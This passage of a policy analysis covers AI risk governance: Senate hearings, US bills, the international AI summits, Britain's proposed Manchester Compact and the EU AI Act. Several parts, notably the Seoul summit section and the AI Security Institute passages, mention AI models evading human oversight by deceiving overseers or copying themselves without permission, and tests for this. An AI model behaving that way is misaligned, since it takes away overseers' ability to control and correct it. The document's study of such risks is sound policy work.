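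Autonomous weapons got even less time. Senator Lindsey Graham, with a minute left, asked whether AI could let a drone select its own target. Altman said "we shouldn't allow that". Graham asked whether it was possible, Altman said "Sure", and the next senator took over. Near the end, Hawley read out his own list of risks from AI, which mentioned neither weapons nor extinction: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behavior and opinions, and damage to elections.

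Two weeks later, Altman and hundreds of others signed the statement on extinction. When the subcommittee met again on July 25, Blumenthal began with the fear of an AI system out of control. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript of that hearing, also titled *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), records him saying that the dangers were "not just extinction but loss of jobs". In May, he had treated extinction as a way of talking about jobs, but in July he named the two as separate dangers and put extinction first.

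Blumenthal's sense of the timing had also changed. In May, Marcus had suggested that AGI might be 50 years away. In July, Blumenthal told the witnesses that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was not decades away, and was perhaps only "a couple of years away". Yoshua Bengio corrected him, saying it might take a few years or a couple of decades.

The table lists the risks roughly in the order in which each witness raised them.

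| Witness | Risks | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI (May) | Lost jobs, manipulation of voters, models that copy themselves, new biological agents | An agency to license the most capable models, safety tests, independent audits |
| Christina Montgomery, IBM (May) | Bias, misinformation, harmful content | Rules for risky uses rather than for the technology, disclosure, impact assessments |
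| Marcus, New York University (May) | Persuasive lies, manipulated elections and markets, bad medical advice, AI agents with internet access | Safety review before wide release, as for new drugs; a Cabinet-level agency; an international body |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (July) | Bias, privacy and misinformation now; biological attacks within two or three years; autonomous models later | A secure supply chain for chips, compulsory tests before release, money for research on testing |
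| Bengio, University of Montreal (July) | Discrimination, disinformation, loss of control | Licenses, international rules, as much spending on safety as on capability, defenses against rogue AI |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley (July) | Loss of control, with bias, disinformation and lost jobs mentioned briefly | A ban on algorithms that decide to kill, a kill switch, recall of systems that break the rules |

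Amodei spent most of his opening statement on biological weapons. He said that some steps in making them require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and that AI had filled in some of these steps in Anthropic's tests, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two or three years. This danger was less familiar to the senators than deepfakes but easier to picture than superintelligence. It also had a predicted timeframe, and models could be tested for the specific abilities involved.

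Despite the new emphasis, Blumenthal's first question to all three witnesses in July was about the 2024 election. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained that the country singer Martina McBride had to refresh a Spotify playlist 13 times before it offered a song by a woman. Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and Kenyan workers who had earned as little as $1.46 an hour screening violent and sexual text for ChatGPT. Nobody asked Russell about his proposed ban on algorithms that decide to kill, although it was second on his list of recommendations.

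### One agency for very different risks

People with different fears supported a new agency. Marcus wanted one because there were so many risks, Altman because future models might be dangerous, and Senator Peter Welch of Vermont because he thought Congress could never keep up with technology. Their support therefore didn't show that they agreed about what the agency should do.

An exchange with Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii in May showed this difference. She described a fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest and asked what kind of licensing could deal with such content. Altman replied that requiring labels on generated images would help, and that this didn't need a licensing agency. He wanted licenses for future systems, as companies moved toward AGI. His proposal would have put few new duties on the products OpenAI was selling at the time.

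Montgomery wanted existing regulators to act on present problems without waiting for a new agency. Blumenthal supported creating one but warned that companies' scientists would "run circles around" it if it lacked money and expertise. Hawley expected the industry to capture the agency, and asked why Congress didn't just let people sue the companies.

Lawsuits work much better for some of these risks than for others. A woman whose face appears in a pornographic deepfake can sue if she can find out who made it, but a worker who loses a job to AI has usually suffered no legal wrong. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and the damages from an engineered pandemic would be more than any company could pay. For the largest risks, a check before release is more useful than a right to compensation afterward.

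In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that would create an independent body to license advanced models and give injured people a right to sue. The subcommittee discussed it that month with Brad Smith of Microsoft, William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor. Smith supported the framework, while Dally dismissed uncontrollable AGI as "science fiction".

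The next two hearings, in early 2024, were narrower and covered journalism and election deepfakes. The subcommittee returned to AGI on September 17, when it heard from Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell, William Saunders and David Evan Harris (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that the leading companies were entirely serious about building AGI. Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI, thought it plausible that someone would build it within three years.

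### Did the industry set the terms?

Leach studied all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony, to see how technology companies influenced senators' beliefs about AI. The method was thematic analysis, in which a researcher marks passages and groups them by theme. Leach marked whole statements, usually about three lines long, and found three recurring ideas:

- **AI will bring tremendous benefits.** Altman spoke of tools that might one day help to cure cancer, while admitting that current systems could not do this.
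- **AI is inevitable.** Dally said that the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey used the same image.
- **AI is a national contest.** Senator Chris Coons of Delaware worried that Chinese AI would strengthen the values of the Chinese Communist Party, and wanted AI that strengthened open markets and democracy.

Leach argues that these ideas protect the companies. Large future benefits make present harms seem worth accepting, inevitability makes limits seem futile, and rivalry with China makes limits seem unpatriotic. The transcripts partly support this argument. In July, Blumenthal said of proposals to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush.

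The study is less convincing about how far these ideas dominated the hearings. Leach is the only author, reports no second coder, and looked from the start for views that served the industry. The paper gives examples of each idea but no counts, so readers can't tell whether senators heard more about benefits than about dangers. In July they probably heard more about dangers. Near the end of that hearing, Blumenthal said of AI's productive uses that "we haven't really talked about them much". Leach quotes this remark as evidence of belief in the benefits.

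The number of witnesses is also inconsistent. Leach's method section and appendix give 21, but the findings describe industry representatives as "ten of sixteen participants". Ten is a clear majority of 16 but slightly less than half of 21. Excluding the four witnesses on journalism and New Hampshire's secretary of state would give 16, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The appendix places only eight of the 21 purely in the technology industry and gives others, including Marcus and Bengio, mixed labels, so the ten must include some witnesses with mixed labels.

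Industry influence does not easily explain the positions of Bengio and Russell, who both proposed measures that would have been bad for AI companies' sales. Leach quotes Russell's estimate that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion as an example of inflated promises. The number was certainly very speculative, but Russell immediately followed it with Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines would eventually take control, and later proposed recalls severe enough to put a company out of business. Bengio wanted governments to stop companies from releasing more of their large models for anyone to download.

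Leach's point about inevitability applies better to them. Both had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, yet neither asked the senators for one. Bengio expected some people to ignore any rules, and wanted laboratories to prepare defenses against the AI those people might build. He may have judged that senators were more likely to pay for research than to stop development. In May, Hawley had asked the witnesses about a pause, and even Marcus, who had also signed the letter, said he supported it "spiritually, not literally".

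Altman and Blumenthal both supported licensing, and Altman agreed that an agency should be able to revoke a license, so Leach goes too far in writing that neither would consider regulation that slowed AI or limited the companies' power. There is better reason to doubt how firmly Altman supported such regulation. By May 2025, he and three other technology executives had urged a different Senate committee to take a hands-off approach, as Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Transcript*.

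A simpler criticism is that the subcommittee heard from companies, professors and news organizations, but from no trade union or civil rights group. It also heard from no Kenyan moderators or unemployed Americans, though senators talked about both.

### What Congress passed

Congress has since passed a law on one kind of deepfake, but not on the job losses that Blumenthal feared most or on licensing advanced AI. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, websites must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement.

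The act had several political advantages. The victims it protects are identifiable, many are teenagers, and almost nobody defends what was done to them. It also places duties on the people who post the images and the sites that host them, so companies that develop AI models can largely continue as before. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2. Digital rights groups objected that the short deadline would lead websites to delete lawful material without checking it. This concern is reasonable because a site has little to gain from defending a disputed picture.

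Political deepfakes are harder to regulate. Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, who sponsored the Take It Down Act with Ted Cruz of Texas, also proposed a ban on deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates, but that bill has not become law. A ban would have to distinguish deception from satire and ordinary exaggeration, and in the July hearing Russell and Blumenthal said they did not want a "Ministry of Truth". Fraud is easier to condemn, but a House bill of March 2025 on AI-assisted financial crime calls only for a strategy, and Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* lists no action on it beyond its introduction.

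Congress's proposals on jobs have been modest. In November 2025, Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill that would make large companies and federal agencies report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor. It has not passed. The bill would only count the losses, and companies would have to decide whether AI or a weak market had caused each one. Better numbers would still be useful, since the witnesses at the 2023 hearings disagreed about whether AI would reduce employment.

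### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

The two senators tried again to regulate advanced AI in September 2025 with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (US Senate, 2025). It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which only very large training runs reach. Their developers would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and the model on request. Anyone who released such a model without taking part would pay a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

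The program would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, weaponization by an adversary, threats to infrastructure, and a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". This definition combines the concerns of the first two hearings, but the bill's limit on computing power would exclude many present harms, such as those caused by small programs that make deepfakes or reject job applicants.

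The definition of loss of control is also very broad. It includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that answers in English when told to use French might count. An office that recorded every such failure could overlook the few serious ones.

The bill requires developers to take part in the program and provide information, but sets no standard that their models must meet. If testers found that a model could help someone make a virus, its developer could apparently still release it. Press coverage made the bill sound stricter. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that developers could not release their models until they met the program's criteria. The bill's requirements are much weaker than the licensing the senators had proposed in 2023, but the Energy Department would have to recommend a permanent system within a year, possibly with licenses, and develop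 options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization.

The bill went to the Commerce Committee, and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists this referral as the last action. Unless enacted, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Blumenthal and Hawley had held their hearings in the Judiciary Committee. Sending the bill to Commerce did not help it, because Cruz, who chairs that committee, favors light regulation. In December 2023 he had blocked their earlier bill to deny AI companies the legal shield that protects websites from lawsuits over what users post. The White House also opposed strict federal rules at the time, while some states passed their own laws on the largest models.

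### AGI as a prize

People at the hearings used nuclear history mainly to argue for restraint. Hawley feared that AI would resemble the atom bomb, and Graham compared a license for AI with a license for a nuclear power plant. Blumenthal cited the Manhattan Project as proof that the country could do something as difficult as controlling AI.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The government would give AI, cloud and data center companies long-term contracts and priority for supplies. The commission described AGI as better than the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most researchers call superintelligence.

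The commission feared that China would get AGI first, while the July witnesses had worried that whoever built it might lose control of it. Amodei, who had both fears, recommended keeping advanced chips from adversaries so that America would have enough of a lead to regulate its own companies strictly. He wanted to use that lead to improve safety, whereas the commission wanted to extend it.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project has weaknesses even for someone who wants America to reach AGI first. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew what they were building and could tell when it worked, but there is no agreed test for AGI. An AGI project would also be harder to keep secret. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI warned that China would notice such a project and might sabotage it. The commission's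 supporters can reply that China may try to build AGI whatever America does, and that a government program would at least give officials more say over how companies develop it.

Congress took a much smaller step in the defense act for 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1535 requires the defense secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee must meet quarterly and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to ETO's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), a summary by a research project that tracks AI laws. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes the committee's members as "top brass".

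The idea came from Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who co-wrote the 2024 Senate plan with three colleagues. His bill, *S. 2604* (US Senate, 2025), had called the group the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The final name is vaguer, but the group's work still covers AGI. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, says the officials must forecast how AI will develop, assess adversaries' progress, and plan for systems such as AGI. They must also propose ways to reduce the risks, so the section treats AGI as both a possible military asset and a danger.

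The steering committee provision was much easier to pass than the Hawley and Blumenthal bill because it requires only that officials hold meetings and write a report, costs companies nothing, and was part of a defense bill that Congress passes every year. People who want to race ahead with AI and people who want to slow down can also both support the committee. The act deals with autonomous weapons in a provision on waivers of the Pentagon's policy, which LawAI, a legal research institute, lists separately from the steering committee.

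## The AI summits, from Bletchley Park to the proposed Manchester Compact

British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety on November 1 and 2, 2023, at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Each summit produced at least one declaration, none of them legally binding.

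The table compares *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the texts collected in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), the Paris *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Digital Watch, 2025) and the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026).

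| Summit | Risks named | Risks called most serious | Weapons and military use | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Bias, privacy, deceptive content, disinformation, misuse and loss of control of the most advanced models | Those of the most advanced models, up to "catastrophic" harm | No mention, though biotechnology and cybersecurity are special concerns | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
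| Seoul, 2024 | The "full spectrum", with two spelled out | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | AI-assisted weapon-making only | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers); China signed neither text |
| Paris, 2025 | False information, market concentration, effects on work, energy use | None | Civil uses of AI only | 58 countries at first, including China; the United States and Britain refused |
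| New Delhi, 2026 | Energy demand and unspecified "security aspects" | None | No mention | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia |

The governments deliberately left out military AI. A note at the top of the Paris statement limits it to "civil applications and use of AI only", in line with the earlier summits. Governments could discuss military AI at the REAIM summits and in the UN talks, and some also issued military texts alongside the civilian ones. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that about 30 countries had joined an American declaration on responsible military use of AI. In Paris, roughly two dozen governments endorsed a separate declaration on keeping AI-enabled weapons under human control.

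### How Bletchley put frontier models first

The British government chose to focus the Bletchley summit on "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones of the day. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023, then appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to lead a taskforce on such models. In September the government announced that the summit would concentrate on misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control. It said it did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or automation, which other international bodies were already discussing. The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023) gives the purpose as finding next steps for "the safe development of frontier AI".

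The House of Commons science committee had given British policymakers broader advice that August. Its interim report, *The Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out twelve challenges, starting with bias and privacy. Employment was tenth, the possible threat to human life was last, and autonomous weapons were not on the list. The committee wanted the summit to discuss all twelve challenges, and it urged the government to introduce an AI bill that autumn.

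Others outside the summit pressed for more attention to present harms. The *Nature* editorial against doomsday talk had appeared in June. Just before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, rights groups and experts complained in an open letter that the organizers had marginalized the people AI affected most. In the speech announcing the military declaration, Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for an old man to lose his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, or for a woman to be threatened with explicit deepfakes by an abusive partner.

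The negotiations were private, so it is hard to say who got which sentence into the declaration, but the result fits these pressures well. The governments first listed privacy, fairness, bias and deceptive content, and affirmed the "necessity and urgency of addressing them". In a longer passage on frontier AI, they then warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks and of possible responses. They ranked frontier risks higher but mostly promised to study them, which the United States and China could both accept.

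The declaration omits some of the best-known fears about AI. Six days before the summit, Sunak had said that in the most extreme case humanity could lose control of AI completely, through "superintelligence". The declaration mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction, and refers more cautiously to "unintended issues of control". It also leaves out job losses, mentioning employment only in a list of areas where people already use AI and where it poses risks. A reader could take that to mean biased hiring software.

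### Severe risks in Seoul

The Seoul ministers were more specific. They wrote that a model might pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The other severe risk was a model that evaded human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Evaluators can test for both, at least partly. For example, they can check whether a chemistry student gets further with the model than with a search engine, or put the model on an isolated computer and see whether it tries to get out.

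The summit declarations thus came to mention weapons, but only as something a terrorist might make with AI's help. For states, the ministers referred to existing law, including the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. They also confined their plans for managing risk to "commercially or publicly available" models, so the plans would not apply to a model that an army trained itself and kept secret.

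Companies made more concrete promises than governments did. Sixteen of them, including the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company could set its own thresholds, and no one could enforce them. The ministers hoped to have proposals for shared thresholds ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains none.

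The emphasis was already starting to shift in Seoul. The leaders treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals" in their shorter declaration, and the ministers gave each its own chapter in their statement.

### Investment and access in Paris and New Delhi

France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit. According to Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025), the summit's statement focuses on public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI at the summit. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

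The United States and Britain both refused to sign but gave different reasons. Vance objected to excessive regulation. The British government said that the statement was not clear enough about how global governance would work in practice and did not deal adequately with national security. Critics suspected that Britain's real motive was to avoid annoying Washington. The government's explanation is still plausible, because Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit and had grounds to be disappointed by a statement that acknowledged the earlier summits' work on safety but added little to it.

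The New Delhi declaration goes further in the same direction. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in it, and "voluntary" appears ten times. Its section on trust recommends "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that allow innovation. It treats work as a matter of training people for an AI economy. Nolan (2026) reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the five-day event also ended with a "$200 billion boost".

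More governments signed this text than any of the others. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* puts the total at 91 countries and organizations, two more than the embassy's list. The United States signed, and a White House adviser told the summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. These positions were consistent because the declaration doesn't propose any governance.

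The change had reasons beyond salesmanship. The government of a country with no frontier laboratory has little influence over how such laboratories test their models, but it can do something about whether its farmers and clinics get to use AI, and being left out is a serious harm too. New Delhi was the first of these summits in a developing country, and its priorities reflect that. However, access and safety conflict over open models. If a company lets anyone download a powerful model, people can train away its refusals to help with weapons. In the declaration, the governments spoke well of open-source applications "where appropriate", but did not discuss when openness stops being appropriate.

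### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Sunak had founded it in November 2023 to test advanced models and to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of control. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, announced the new name. His department said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

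The new remit still covered some present harms. The institute set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make sexual images of children. The criterion was apparently whether somebody commits a crime. Making an abusive deepfake therefore counted as a security problem, but a bank's use of software that turns down too many Black applicants did not, even if it affected more people. Discrimination law still applied to the bank, but the government's best-equipped team of AI testers would no longer make such cases a priority.

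Loss of control stayed in the institute's program, although the announcement did not emphasize it. Researchers there continued to test whether models could deceive their overseers or copy themselves. "Security" is an odd label for this work, because a company can lose control of its own model without any attack. But the label made the work easier to defend to ministers and allies who had tired of the word "safety".

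### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific review, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to its second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out in February, two weeks before the New Delhi summit. The report sorts risks by how they arise and does not rank them by seriousness.

| Risk | Where it appears | Main finding in early 2026 |
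|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media | Malicious use | Criminals use it for fraud, blackmail and sexual abuse, and the victims of sexual deepfakes are mostly women and girls |
| AI-assisted weapon-making | Malicious use | Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons |
| Loss of control | Malfunctions | Current models lacked the necessary abilities but were improving at some of them; experts disagreed about the likelihood |
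| Jobs | Systemic risks | No clear effect on total employment, but some signs of weaker demand for junior workers in exposed occupations |

Much like Grey and Segerie's, this arrangement groups intended harms together, so a fake nude photograph is in the same chapter as a nerve agent. It puts loss of control next to ordinary unreliability, such as a chatbot inventing a legal case. A minister with a limited budget would also need to know how many people each failure could hurt.

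The report has no section on autonomous weapons. One reason is that it covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, while most autonomous weapons use specialized software that recognizes a few kinds of target. Another is that the summits are restricted to civil AI. The first reason is weakening as armies adopt models like Claude, because a general-purpose model could in principle assign targets to a group of drones. The report would then have to leave out that use because it is military, even though it covers the technology.

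The 2026 edition dropped the 2025 edition's separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, and concentrated on newer risks from the most advanced AI. The scientists' report thus moved toward catastrophic risk while the politicians' declarations moved away from it. By February 2026 the two differed so much that the New Delhi declaration does not mention the report. The United States had backed the 2025 edition but did not back the 2026 edition.

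### The Manchester Compact

Loss of control returned to the top of a government's agenda nine months later. On November 30, 2026 Andy Burnham, who had become Britain's prime minister in July, gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the House of Commons committees. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, named after the city that will host their summit. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails", given here in simpler words:

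1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. **Openness.** Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. **Independent checks.** Outside experts can verify that developers are managing the risks.
4. **Benefit.** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

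Burnham warned that AI may soon improve itself "without human direction" because companies increasingly use AI to build its successors. He thought elected governments should decide the technology's future, and he proposed an international agreement that people must always keep control.

Burnham's evidence came largely from a letter by the AI Security Institute, which he asked it to publish that afternoon. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. It also wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". Burnham read the caveat to the MPs, but his office's statement included no caveat in the sentence saying that the world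 "is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

The warning was easier to grasp because a cyberattack the week before had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack, and told the committee that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI "could tip into a technology that creates significant harm", and reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account. Burnham's "tipping point" could therefore refer either to AI that builds its own successors or to criminals with better hacking tools.

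These are different risks, but the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, gives a good reason to connect them. If AI speeds up AI research, models that can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons will arrive sooner, and developers and governments will have less time to test each model and design safeguards. This would be true even if no system ever escaped human control, so a government that doubts that more speculative risk still has a reason to watch how quickly companies automate their research.

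The proposed compact leaves out most of the present harms listed at Bletchley. Its four guardrails do not mention bias or privacy, and Burnham presented job creation as a possible benefit of AI. The guardrails do not mention autonomous weapons either. Taken literally, his principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" would cover a drone that picks its own targets, and campaigners against killer robots have asked for much the same thing since 2013. But the G20 includes the United States and Russia, which had resisted new legal limits on such weapons in Geneva just over a week earlier. Adding weapons to the compact would probably have ended its chances before talks began.

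The first guardrail is the hardest to meet. In the same letter, the institute wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. A developer could not honestly promise to keep such a system under control, so a strict version of the guardrail would mean not building it until the techniques improved. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, but he did not propose such a delay. Transparency and independent testing are more modest aims, but governments could start on them now, and they would give some warning if developers were losing control of a system.

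### First reactions

Most early commentary concerned whether the largest AI powers would take part. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports British leadership on loss of control but notes that Burnham needs the United States and China on board. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek news report based on *Politico*'s coverage, describes a "coalition of the willing" facing a diplomatic minefield, with obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, disagreements at home and a very tight timetable.

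The American objections came before the compact had a name. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies, ahead of the leaders' summit in Miami in December. The compact might avoid this objection, since existing institutes could carry out the outside checks, but the White House may well object to the checks themselves. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) offers some hope, describing talks on AI between the two governments while President Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. According to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), Burnham has presented Britain as an "honest broker", a role that is less useful if the two main parties are already talking to each other.

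Britain's own law is another weak point. In October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that British legislators were caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harm. Narayan had just claimed that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power and data centers to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. He saw no need for "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed books or pictures risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but is unlikely to have committed a crime.

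Copyright law is poorly suited to preventing a loss of control of AI. A company could pay for every book it used and still build an extremely dangerous model, and one that trained its model abroad would not have to follow British rules on training. Until Parliament passes more relevant legislation, Burnham will be asking other governments to accept independent checks that British law does not require.

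The timetable may matter as much as the wording. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the Miami meeting, but G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until November 2027. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait that long. If companies keep automating their research at the pace he described, they could train several more generations of models before the leaders meet to sign the compact.

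## The EU AI Act: one law, separate compartments

The European Union already requires some of the checks that Burnham wants other governments to accept. Its Artificial Intelligence Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, including foreign ones. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, Smuha contrasts the Act's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that most regulators have preferred.

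The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Act in April 2021 as a kind of product-safety law. EU rules for toys and elevators depend on what the product is for and how badly it could hurt someone, and the Commission treated AI in much the same way. The Act therefore has separate compartments. It bans a few uses, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, requires labels on deepfakes, and places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. It has no rules for autonomous weapons or jobs lost to automation.

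### Five systems under one law

| System | Provision | Main duty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous drone built for an army | Article 2(3) | None, because the Act does not apply | Nobody |
| Software that ranks job applicants | Article 6(2) and Annex III | Check the data for bias, keep records, let a person oversee the software | National market surveillance authority |
| Face-recognition database filled from the open internet | Article 5(1)(e) | Do not build, sell or use the AI that creates it | National market surveillance authority |
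| Deepfake video in an advertisement | Article 50(2) and (4) | The software's maker marks the file, and the advertiser tells viewers | National authority for the advertiser; the AI Office for a software maker that also built the underlying model |
| Very capable general-purpose model | Articles 51, 52 and 55 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents | AI Office, which is part of the Commission |

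Suppose an employer in Lyon buys software that ranks applicants. The developer must document how the software works and design it so that a person can overrule its rankings. The employer must assign someone competent to overrule them and tell applicants about the software. But developers of hiring software certify their own compliance, so an inspector may not look at the documents until a rejected applicant complains.

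Article 5(1)(e) bans AI that builds or expands face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of faces from the internet or security cameras (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The American company Clearview AI built its database of billions of photographs this way. As Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out, the ban applies to steps that come before anyone recognizes a face, so a regulator can act before the database has harmed a particular person.

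Deepfakes are mostly legal if the publisher discloses them. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, whoever uses AI to make one must disclose that it is "artificially generated or manipulated", with a lighter duty for obvious art and satire. A political party could show a labelled fake video of an opponent unless another law forbade it. Requiring disclosure mostly avoids the problem of satire that American attempts at a ban have faced. Fraudsters will not label their fakes, so the mark that the software's maker must put in the file matters more against them, but it will help only if it survives editing and websites check for it.

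The maximum fines are not proportional to the possible harm. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* puts them at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for developers of general-purpose models. A company that scrapes facial images could be fined more than twice as large a share of its turnover as one that neglects the risk of an engineered pandemic. There is some logic to this, because scraping is deliberate and misjudging a new model may be an honest mistake. Still, a 3% fine is small for a company that believes it is about to be the first to develop AGI.

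### Why the Act leaves out the military

Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a government or a company. *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies the exclusion partly on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states alone. It also describes international law as "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force.

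The argument from the treaties is strong, because the EU cannot regulate areas over which its members never gave it power. The argument from international law is less reassuring, because the UN talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a binding rule. European Student Think Tank's *Blind spots in AI governance* (2025) relates the exclusion to an old distinction between "high politics", such as war, which states keep under their own control, and "low politics", such as trade. The distinction fits the Act well, because the Act's main legal basis is the EU's power to run a single market.

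Many systems have both military and civilian uses. A drone whose software spots people from the air could find lost hikers or enemy soldiers.

| Who has the drone | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| An army, which bought it from a company that supplies only armies | No |
| Flood rescuers who borrow it from that army | Yes, and the rescuers must make sure it complies |
| An army and a mountain rescue service, which bought it from the same company | Yes for the company, but not for the army's use |
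| An army that bought a civilian version and armed it | Not for the army's use |

A general-purpose model like Claude resembles a drone sold to both civilian and military customers. The model's developer has to test it for dangers before selling it in Europe, but an army that used it to choose targets would have no duties under the Act.

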